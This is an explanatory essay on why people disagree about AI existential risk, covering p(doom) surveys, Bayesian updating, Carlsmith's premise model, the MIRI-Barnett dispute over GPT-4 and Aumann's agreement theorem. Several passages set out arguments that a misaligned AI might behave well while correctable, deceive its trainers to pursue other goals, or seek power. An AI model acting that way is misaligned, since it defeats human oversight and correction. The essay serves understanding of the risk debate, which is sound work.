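# Changing Minds in Disagreements about AI Risk, and Knowing When to Stop

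## What do people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

In this debate, AI risk means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Some authors also include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The debate became widely known in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It made headlines again in September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned with a warning about extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported a rise in questions about "p(doom)", slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing such a catastrophe.

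The people who worry most, "the concerned", argue in steps. Companies keep making their systems more capable, and at some point a system could surpass people at every cognitive task, perhaps suddenly, if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Developers train a system instead of writing out its goals, and training can leave it with goals they never intended, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls misalignment. A misaligned system might behave well for as long as its developers can correct it, and follow its own aims afterwards. It could kill people without malice, because humans depend on resources that it could put to other uses. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces this point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If that happened, nobody would get a second try. In a slower version of the argument, institutions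 hand their work to AI one by one, and people gradually lose influence over each of them without any system going rogue.

Skeptics dispute different parts of the argument. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman grants that some existing systems improve parts of their own learning machinery, but he sees no demonstration of self-improvement that sustains itself. He compares the problem to the synthesis of life, where chemists have produced many components but still cannot assemble a cell. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. He argues that engineers will first build something as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, and that if some systems go rogue, good ones can fight them. The investor Marc Andreessen objects to the form of the whole argument because, in his view,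 it offers no testable hypothesis. LeCun and Andreessen made their cases in podcast interviews, which *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) later analyzed premise by premise.

### Credences and the published estimates

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and an update is a change in that credence in response to evidence or argument. The right size of update depends on the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose auditors catch a new AI system hiding its aims, and Ana and Ben agree that this is three times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Ana's credence in catastrophe was 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 3, or 50%. Ben's credence was 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, and the same multiplication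 gives 3 to 999, or about 0.3%. Both interpreted the evidence the same way and updated correctly, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. Ben would need seven independent findings of that strength, including this one, to pass 50%.

Real people disagree as much as Ana and Ben do, and some disagree more. The lowest figures in the table below come from forecasters. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites the median answer of a group of superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports on AIRO, a project in which AI models do the forecasting. Surveys of researchers give higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes the 2023 results, and a Czech news report, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník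 velkých AI laboratoří*, includes those of a later survey by the research group AI Impacts. Well-known individuals have also given figures, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites several of these in support of a treaty.

| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's AI forecasters, 2026 | under 0.5%; under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | Harford |
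| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Lohn |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (1,489 answers) | median 10%, mean 18% | extinction or permanent severe disempowerment | none | Smartmania |
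| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Harford |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner, 2023 | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2026 | about 50% | extinction | none | Smartmania |
| Dan Hendrycks, AI safety researcher, 2021 and 2023 | 20%, then 80% | extinction after loss of control | none | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
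| Yudkowsky; Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist (list of 2025) | over 95%; 99.9% | "doom", which people define differently | none | Grey and Segerie |

The estimates differ partly because they are for different events, as the events column shows. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of humanity with recovery still possible, so they would not call a billion deaths an existential catastrophe. They would use that term for a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, even if it killed no one. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction. Two people with the same expectations about the future can therefore report different numbers if only one of them counts the dictatorship.

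Deadlines do similar work. Hubinger's "over 10%" covers ten years, and Irving's "about 50%" covers all of time. A person who expected a steady 10% per decade from 2026 would give about 54% by 2100, so the two men need not disagree at all. (Few people do think the risk is steady, which is one more thing a bare percentage leaves unsaid.)

Estimates can also differ because the questions set different conditions. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, and a 50% chance that it will, should give a 10% chance of catastrophe overall, assuming weaker AI poses no such risk. Survey writers often add or remove such conditions. Organisers of a public event at Harvard used a question from the 2023 survey of researchers but inserted the word "unimpeded", and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists this as one reason the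 two sets of answers are not directly comparable. Within the 2023 survey itself, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on how the question was framed, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

More precise wording would not remove the disagreement, though. In a 2023 study, a group of skeptics and a group of people concerned about AI risk answered the same question, with the same deadline of 2100. The skeptics gave a probability of 0.1%, and the concerned group gave 25%.

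### What a single number leaves out

One person's estimate can also vary. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, appears at 50% in one list and at 10–20% in another. In a recent interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks the problem is asking for a probability at all. He imagines a six-sided die of which a player has seen three faces, one star and two blanks. The player might extrapolate and put the chance of a star at 1/3. But the player has evidence for a star on only one of the six faces, so Belief, Lohn's term for the strength of the evidence in favour, is 1/6. The player can rule out a star on only two faces, so Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting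 the evidence against, is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance. If the player knew all six faces, ignorance would be zero, and the probability, Belief and Plausibility would be equal. Lohn expects ignorance to dominate for AI catastrophe, which has no history of repeated events.

He therefore wants experts to divide their confidence into three parts that sum to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). On his account the ordinary probability is C/(C+N). This has an odd consequence for the skeptics and the concerned:

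| | C | N | I | C/(C+N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the two groups would see the same amount of evidence for catastrophe. Their 250-fold disagreement would be entirely about the evidence against it and how much is unknown.

Lohn made the numbers up to show that this is possible. Nobody asked the two groups for their triplets, and he thinks the record of their reasoning suggests that they differed on the case for catastrophe too. The size of the gap also depends heavily on his conversion rule. C/(C+N) leaves ignorance out, and a rule that split it evenly between the two outcomes would turn the same triplets into about 25% and 50%, a factor of two. Lohn concedes that his method, like the old one, is an attempt "to quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had less practice with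 it. His modest proposal survives these objections. He suggests asking people for a probability, then asking them separately how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Some disputes are about words, such as whether a permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe. The parties can end that dispute quickly by saying which outcomes they mean.

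Other disagreements are about facts that somebody could check soon. LeCun claims that a language model gives no meaningful help with building biological weapons beyond what search engines and libraries already provide. An experimenter can give one group of volunteers a model and another group a search engine, and compare how they do on harmless stand-in tasks. Argument is needed only to get both sides to commit beforehand to what each result would mean, so that the result can settle the disagreement.

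Disagreements about the long term are harder to settle. LeCun expects AI capabilities to grow slowly enough for guardrails to keep pace, while Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves until no guarantee about them holds. No current experiment can show which forecast is right. But people can still break each forecast into claims about causes, and some of those claims have consequences that will be visible within a year or two.

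A fourth kind of dispute is about which methods of reasoning to trust. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many logical steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use. Andreessen's complaint about untestable hypotheses is another example. Argument is least effective in this kind of dispute, because the skeptic has learned to discount careful chains of reasoning, and a demand for test results will not impress someone who believes that the decisive test is the catastrophe. A record of how well multi-step arguments have held up on other subjects might move either of them, but compiling one takes research that cannot be done in a conversation.

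Finally, people disagree about values and policy. Gowers describes a colleague's plan to recruit mathematicians to AI safety. The reasoning is that if they cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation. A critic might accept the 0.1% and still deny that multiplying a small probability by a huge number should settle what mathematicians do with their careers. Supporters of the plan can show the critic what this position would imply in other cases. If the critic accepts those implications, the two sides have to bargain or vote.

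### What podcast guests disagreed about

Truong and colleagues tried to measure which of these disputes dominate, using episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently reduced each guest's remarks on AI's effects to conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third reconciled their output. Each premise was labeled factual, forecast, causal, definitional or evaluative.

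They then paired every optimistic line of reasoning about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these, the conclusions conflicted, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both. Within each conflicting pair, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and marked a contradiction as a "root" if it did not depend on another one.

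| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

So the guests disagreed about what causes what and about what will happen, but seldom about the many facts they stated. LeCun and Yampolskiy are a typical pair. The models found seven contradictions between them and traced these to three underlying questions: whether capability arrives gradually, whether good AI systems can contain bad ones, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no recovery. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable. Across the whole set, Truong and colleagues see one recurring division, between guests who think of AI as an artefact that its makers can design and control and guests who think of it as a process whose behaviour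 goes beyond what its makers foresee.

If that is right, evidence could help resolve most of this disagreement. Truong and colleagues suggest that forecasts can shift as evidence accumulates and that research and critical tests can narrow causal disputes, but that disagreements over definitions and values need translation, reframing or negotiation.

The finding covers only what people said aloud, on one show, to one host, and these guests are not a representative sample of the public or of researchers. Someone might also talk about mechanisms when their disagreement comes from a difference in values. Truong and colleagues reply that their models also reconstruct unstated premises (42.5% of the evaluative ones were implicit), and that a separate, months-long exchange between forecasters and experts suggested the same conclusion. But the reconstructed premises are a language model's guesses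 at what a speaker left out. Two doctoral students checked the extracted reasoning for thirty summaries. In the first round, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains of reasoning. After revisions, they found no fabrications and one missing conclusion.

A more awkward limit is that the scheme has no type for disputes about method, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. Andreessen's objection, for example, was split across three other types. His remark that the arguments lack testable hypotheses was classified as a factual premise, his view that untestable claims are religious speculation as a definitional one, and his demand for extraordinary proof as an evaluative one. Disputes about method are the kind that argument does least to resolve, and because they are scattered through the table's other rows, the table can't show how common they are.

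## How does a concession differ from a change of view?

To concede is to grant a point in a discussion, whether or not one's overall view changes. A change of view is a lasting change in the credence at issue, which shows in the person's later predictions and decisions. Either can happen without the other. When Ben, the skeptic with a credence of 0.1%, tells Ana "fair enough, you're right about that", she may believe she has changed his mind, but he may only have conceded a point. He can concede three points and still have a credence of 0.1%, or concede nothing all evening and notice a month later that he has settled at 1%.

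Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, two philosophers who study argument, drew a related line in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*. A speaker's commitments are the claims that the speaker has taken on in the discussion, and the other party can hold the speaker to them. Anyone with a transcript can list them. Beliefs are what the speaker actually thinks, and a transcript can't settle that. Walton and Krabbe also separate asserting a claim from conceding it. Someone who asserts a claim has to defend it on request, while someone who concedes it only lets the other party use it as a premise. (Some codes of debate require people to retract a claim they have failed to defend. That too is a rule about commitments, and a person can obey it without believing anything new.)

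In 1958, the psychologist Herbert Kelman studied the gap between public and private opinion. He used the term compliance for cases where people express a view to win approval or avoid a penalty, and drop it when nobody with power over them is watching. In internalization, which other psychologists often call private acceptance, people adopt a view because it fits with what they already believe and value, and they express it whoever is listening. In an intermediate case, identification, people sincerely hold a view because it belongs to a person or group they want to resemble. To tell these apart, Kelman had students listen to a speaker and then give their opinions on a questionnaire the speaker would see, on an anonymous one, and again later in a different setting. Identification could plausibly occur on both sides of the AI debate. A newcomer to a safety organization can pick up its members'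 estimates along with their slang, and a student in a department that laughs at AI risk can come to dismiss it too.

### Three ways to grant a point

If Ana argues that training will probably leave advanced AI systems with goals their developers never intended, Ben might answer, "Suppose it does. They still couldn't take over." He has granted the point for the sake of argument, and he is committed to it only while they discuss what would follow from it. Ana would be wrong to cite it later as his view.

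Or he might say, "All right, training will do that. But we'd catch such a system long before it could do harm." Here he has really given up a claim and is defending his conclusion on another ground. Ana may find this slippery, and whether she is right depends on whether Ben already had this reason in mind. If he always thought that detection was the main protection, he has told her something useful about where they disagree. If he came up with it just now because he needed an answer, his credence probably never rested on the reasons he gave.

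He might also say, "You're right, and I'm now at 0.2%." That is an update. It sounds insultingly small, and Ana may suspect that he is humoring her, but its size is arithmetically justified.

### How far one premise can move the total

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He had in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans using a realistic picture of the world. He broke the case for concern into six premises and gave each a credence that assumes the premises before it are true, so multiplying the credences gives the probability that all six are true.

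| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
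| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Suppose somebody persuades Carlsmith that he has badly underrated the difficulty in premise 3, and he raises its probability from 40% to 80%. This would be a large concession on one of the most contested questions in the field, but it would only raise the total from about 5% to about 10%. Even certainty about premise 3 would bring the total only to about 13%, because a premise that starts at 40% can raise the product by a factor of 2.5 at most.

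A skeptic can reverse his position on a premise and still think the overall risk is low. Suppose Ben's credences in the six premises are 50%, 60%, 10%, 35%, 10% and 95%, which multiply to 0.1%. Ana then convinces him to raise his credence in premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build, from 10% to 80%. His total rises eightfold, but only to 0.8%, and Ana still thinks he is complacent.

Whatever persuaded him about premise 3 may also bear on the other premises. If it was a string of failed attempts to correct misbehaving systems, those failures are also a reason to expect damage after deployment, and perhaps to doubt that people could contain it. Raising premises 3, 4 and 5 in Carlsmith's list to 80% each brings the overall probability to about 25%, the figure that the concerned group gave in the 2023 study. People who consider each premise in isolation will update too little, so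 a small update after a large concession is honest only if the person has checked whether the same evidence affects other premises.

Rejecting a single premise can change the result much more. If premise 3 is false, the product is zero. But this rules out only one route to catastrophe, and Carlsmith says that his is one version of the worry among several. Suppose Ana sees three independent routes and gives each a 10% chance: AI systems that seize power, people who use AI to build weapons, and a gradual loss of human influence. Her total is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If Ben then convinces her that the first route has no chance of happening, her total falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Had she given that route only a 2% chance, the same refutation would have lowered her total only from about 21% to 19%.

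In practice, routes are rarely independent. A good argument that AI progress will soon stall would lower all three of Ana's at once. Someone who produces a new route each time an old one fails is doing what Ben did when he offered a defense he had thought of ten seconds earlier. Ana can avoid both this habit and the suspicion of it by writing down her routes and their shares before the discussion starts.

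### Accepting an argument without feeling its force

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. No opponent had pressed him to change it. In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he explains that soon after publication he looked at what his original number implied. He had given 65% to the development of the relevant systems by 2070 and about 5% to catastrophe, which meant about an 8% chance of this catastrophe if such systems arrived. He tried to imagine facing a machine that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he expected to be more than 8% scared.

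The essay attributes this to a split between his head and his gut. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and brought up the film *I, Robot*. He later came to take the argument seriously, but it stayed abstract. He could picture burned cities after a nuclear war, but when he asked a colleague how to picture AI killing everyone, the colleague said "whirling knives". At a gut level he still expected life to stay normal. Then he tried the new language models of the early 2020s and felt alarmed, although he had expected such progress and could name nothing in it that contradicted his earlier beliefs.

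This is a third condition, alongside conceding a point and changing one's view. Carlsmith had sincerely accepted the argument, rather than complying with anybody, but he hadn't let it affect his estimate.

He illustrates the problem with an example about a future model he calls GPT-6. A person thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If they actually met such a model, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it turned out unimpressive, they would put it at 10%. Their credence today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. From a distance, though, the scary case doesn't feel scary, so they put the chance of catastrophe in that case at only 20% and arrive at 18% overall. In principle, somebody could exploit this mistake. Suppose the person owns a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. They would agree today to sell it for $30 if the model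 proves scary smart, because they think it would be worth $20 in that case. If the model does prove scary smart, they will value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

As a general rule, people should give no more than a one-in-*x* chance to their credence ever growing *x*-fold. Someone at 1% should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. The rule applies to anyone who says, "I'll worry when the scientific establishment does." If that has a 10% chance of happening and would take them to 1%, they should already be at 0.1%. The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. A person at 99.99% is claiming a less than 1% chance that anything will ever bring them down to 99%.

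By this rule, Carlsmith should have thought it less than 50% likely in 2021 that his estimate would double, but it more than doubled. He says that new evidence could "maybe" justify the jump, but that he was probably just wrong and the best response is to say "oops". He doesn't want anyone to keep a bad number to look consistent.

A skeptic can fairly object that fear of a nearby danger is a poor guide to how likely it is. Someone with a phobia of flying will estimate a higher chance of a crash once on board, but shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith raises this example himself and calls the matter a judgment call. He trusts his future self because he will have seen more by then, and he adds that he should also take it seriously if his future self turns out calmer. His account shows that a person can agree with every step of an argument and still give an estimate that the argument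 doesn't support. Because it is one person's introspection about one revision, it can't show that people in general underrate risks they have accepted in theory.

### Did GPT-4 oblige MIRI to update?

In 2023 there was a public dispute about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, should make a concession, change its view, or do neither. MIRI's members had written for years about how hard it would be to give a superintelligent AI safe goals. Then OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that answered moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Some observers said MIRI had been wrong and should admit it. MIRI's researchers said these critics had misunderstood the old argument.

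Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, wrote the most careful version of the critics' case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He grants that MIRI never expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, and that GPT-4's good answers don't prove that it cares about anything. His claim is about a step between understanding human values and caring about them, which he calls value identification or value specification. This step is to produce an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. An AI that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide such a function, because it could still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett argues that developers nearly have one with GPT-4, because they can describe an outcome in words, ask whether it is good, and read the answer.

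He then collects passages to show that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a building asks a genie to move her further from its center, and the genie does so without keeping her safe. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI. Barnett concludes that MIRI had expected both specifying the function and getting an AI to care about it to be hard. Since the first now looks easier, he thinks MIRI's people should become somewhat more optimistic.

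Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human wishes mattered because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and getting it into the AI's predictions would not do that. He compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might well use the bearings if anyone could build it, but having them is no reason to think anyone can.

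Another defender of MIRI's position explained why preferences should be so much harder to get right than beliefs. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to mistakes, but an AI with the wrong preferences can be just as good at astrophysics as one with the right preferences. A critic answered that developers choose what training rewards, so if half of the training examples reward decent behavior, bad preferences will lose the AI as much reward as bad physics. The defender replied that an AI would collect the same rewards if it wanted something else entirely and believed that pleasing its trainers would help it get what it wanted.

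Barnett protested that he had carefully avoided making the claim Yudkowsky was refuting, and his post bears him out. The record partly supports each of them on what MIRI used to say. Barnett quotes a MIRI research agenda in which MIRI called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out human intentions in full for a machine. In the same passage, MIRI wrote that an AI must be built to pursue the right goals as well as figure them out, and recommended letting systems learn values from data, which is roughly how GPT-4 acquired its moral knowledge. MIRI therefore did present specifying human intentions as a real difficulty, but it didn't call this the whole difficulty or rule out the kind of solution that was later found.

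A pessimist at MIRI could concede Barnett's whole point and still change their estimate of catastrophe so little that an observer would think they had ignored him. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe requires both a good specification and an AI that cares about it, and that the pessimist gave these chances of 50% and 2%. The chance of catastrophe is then 99%. If GPT-4 convinced the pessimist that specification was completely solved, that estimate would fall only to 98%. These numbers are invented, but Barnett's own caricature of MIRI puts 99% of the problem in pointing an AI at any chosen goal and 1% in choosing the goal.

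The reply "the hard part was always elsewhere" is unsatisfying because people say it both when it is true and when they are retreating, and only what they wrote beforehand can show which. Yudkowsky wished that somebody had archived his old conversations so he could point to them. One participant on MIRI's side remembered predicting, in 2021 or early 2022, that language models would have no more difficulty with ethical questions than with other questions, and so was not surprised by GPT-4. Another commenter pointed out that Barnett was asking about an update between 2007 and 2023. GPT-3 had come out in 2020, so most of the surprise could already have happened by 2021.

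On MIRI's side, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that neither of them had foreseen such language ability so early, and called this an update to some of their models of AI. In another reply, MIRI's side called the central place of large language models in AI "a small update in favor of alignment success", since developers might manage to make readable sentences part of how a system thinks. But they called the rise of deep learning as a whole "a huge update against" alignment success, because its inner workings are so opaque. MIRI's side did concede a point and update, but their overall update was in the opposite direction from the one Barnett wanted.

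Yudkowsky had responded to GPT-3 in a similar way. In an earlier written discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether the model's abilities supported a rival picture of AI progress. Yudkowsky's reply is a clear example of a partial concession. He said the abilities were some evidence for that picture, and he credited Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction. But he said they were not enough to convince him that a much larger model of the same design would match humans.

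The 2023 dispute did not end as neatly, partly because the two sides could not find a prediction they disagreed about. Barnett offered to bet that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do, but MIRI's researchers expected the same. When pressed to name something models would fail to do, Soares suggested training one only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. He doubted that it would come up with the indirect methods researchers have since proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want after long reflection. But he warned that this would only tangentially test the ability he had in mind.

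The remaining disagreement was about usefulness. A defender of MIRI remarked that a programmer could always have told a machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and that nobody thinks this makes a superintelligence safe. Critics replied that a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and lacks its context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine's own thinking. This disagreement can't be settled with quotations from 2008, because it is about engineering.

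### What would make MIRI close up shop?

Earlier in 2023, Soares had explained in a post why he no longer tried to resolve old disagreements with particular colleagues. In the comments, one reader complained that the field of AI alignment would carry on no matter how well anyone criticized any one part of it. Another disagreed, writing that a good enough refutation of the claim that AI won't have human-friendly values by default would cause MIRI to "throw a party and close ...".

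A third commenter didn't believe it, because weaker and narrower systems might kill everyone before sufficiently advanced AI arrived, even if that AI reliably came to share human values. The person who had promised the party answered that this supposed less than "AI will have friendly values by default," which covers those earlier systems too. If only sufficiently advanced AI ended up with friendly values, there would still be a dangerous period before it arrived, and MIRI would more likely stay open and try to hurry humanity through it.

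The two commenters agreed that refuting one premise could overturn MIRI's whole view if every route to catastrophe depended on it, but they had slightly different premises in mind. Asking someone whether they would change their mind if a premise were refuted is useful only once both people have written that premise down in the same words.

### Signs that a view has changed

The simplest test of a change of view is to ask again later. If Ben says 1% today, someone can ask him again in a month, when Ana isn't in the room. Kelman's later questionnaire served the same purpose. But a single follow-up can mislead. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others he has to remind himself why anybody would expect a coup by AI systems. The researcher Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate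 depends on which part it is. Asking Ben on an unusual day could therefore hide a real change or suggest one that hasn't happened. Even if he gives the same answer each time, he may be remembering what he said before and trying to be consistent.

A new view should also alter other predictions. If Ben now thinks that safe systems are much harder to build, he should expect more incidents in which deployed systems pursue aims nobody gave them. But some predictions change without any change of view. Carlsmith, borrowing from Grace, describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger, so the passenger puts the chance of dying at 8%. A mile further on, the passenger doesn't see the sign that would have announced "no waterfall", and raises the 8% to 10% without changing their view of how dangerous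 waterfalls are. Similarly, a skeptic who has always thought that advanced AI would carry a small risk will report a higher number as advanced AI gets closer. Asking how likely catastrophe is if the systems arrive avoids mistaking this increase for a change of view. Someone who has really changed their mind may also still make the same predictions as before, because they haven't worked out what else follows from the new view, as Carlsmith hadn't in 2021.

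A bet is harder to fake than polite agreement, but nobody could collect the winnings after extinction, so the odds at which Ben would bet on it reveal little about his credence. He and Ana have to bet on something that would happen sooner, and they may not agree on what, as Barnett and Soares found. Decisions are also imperfect evidence of a change of view, because they depend on more than credence. Someone who already works full time on AI risk with a credence of 5% has no obvious reason to act differently at 10%. Someone else might join a safety organization for the salary, or stay at an AI company for the colleagues, without any change in credence.

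A final test is whether the person states the new view without being asked and can give the reasons for it. This rules out most concessions made to end an argument. However, a fluent speaker whose friends or employer reward the view could still pass, and the test misses people who have changed their minds but would rather not say so. Carlsmith suspects that embarrassment, tribal loyalty and status do more to keep people from changing their minds than respect for their earlier reasoning does. A skeptic who spent years mocking AI risk in public, or a worried person whose friends all share the worry, might admit a change of view on an anonymous form long before admitting it in a debate.

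## Should well-informed people end up agreeing?

Ana and Ben can argue for a whole evening without either changing their credence. In theory, this should not happen if both are honest, reason perfectly and began from the same assumptions. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

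A prior is the set of credences a person would have before receiving any particular information, and a posterior is a credence that takes the person's information into account. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The theorem doesn't require the two people to have the same evidence, or even to know each other's evidence.

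### A game with four cards

Aumann's example with four equally likely states can be described as a card game. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ana and Ben want to know the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. The dealer tells Ana only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Ben only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules.

| Card | Ana's credence | Ben's credence |
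|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the card is the 1. Ana knows it isn't the 4, so she knows that Ben's credence is 1/3. Ben knows that Ana's is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 whatever the card. They know each other's credences and still disagree. This is consistent with the theorem because the credences are not common knowledge. For all Ben knows, the card is the 3, in which case Ana couldn't tell whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

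Now they announce their credences in turn. Ana says 1/2, and Ben learns nothing from it. Ben says 1/3, so everyone can rule out the 4. If the card were the 3, Ana would now know it and drop to 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Ben rules out the 3 as well and moves to 1/2.

The proof of the theorem starts with all the states that Ana and Ben's common knowledge leaves open, which at the end of the card game are 1 and 2. Ana's credence must have the same value, *p*, in every one of them, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. An onlooker who knew only that the truth was somewhere among these states would have to average Ana's possible credences, and since these are all *p*, the onlooker's credence is *p* too. The same reasoning applied to Ben's credence, *q*, shows that the onlooker's credence is *q*. The onlooker has one prior and one piece of information, and so only one credence, which means that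 *p* = *q*.

### How announcements lead to agreement

The card game ends in agreement, and in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis (1982) showed that this holds more generally. If two people with a common prior each distinguish only finitely many possibilities, and they keep announcing their credences and revising them, they will agree after a finite number of steps. They may show no sign of converging until the last step. For any number *n*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting figures for *n* − 1 steps and then agree at step *n*.

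Two people can agree on a probability without using all the evidence they have between them. In an example from a LessWrong review of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's *We Can't Disagree Forever*, two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. Each says 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once, and neither learns anything however often they repeat their estimates. If both rolled a six and one of them reveals their roll, the other's credence rises from 1/6 to 1. The paper proves that such cases are rare, because if the dice were even slightly unfair, each roll would produce a slightly different credence, from which the other person could work out the roll. But people can't count on this when they discuss AI, because they don't report their credences to several decimal places.

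The review also warns against treating the process as haggling, in which one person bids 10%, the other bids 90%, and they settle somewhere in between. Each is supposed to work out what the other must have seen, which can take both of them outside the range they started with. If Ana's 25% and Ben's 0.1% were both below their common prior and rested on independent evidence, pooling that evidence would take them both below 0.1%.

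A figure alone often isn't enough for this. Aumann imagines people who know nothing about a coin's bias. Someone who has seen it land heads once should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If they don't know how many tosses the other has seen, they can't easily tell how much weight the other's 2/3 deserves. Lohn's proposal to ask forecasters separately about their evidence would help.

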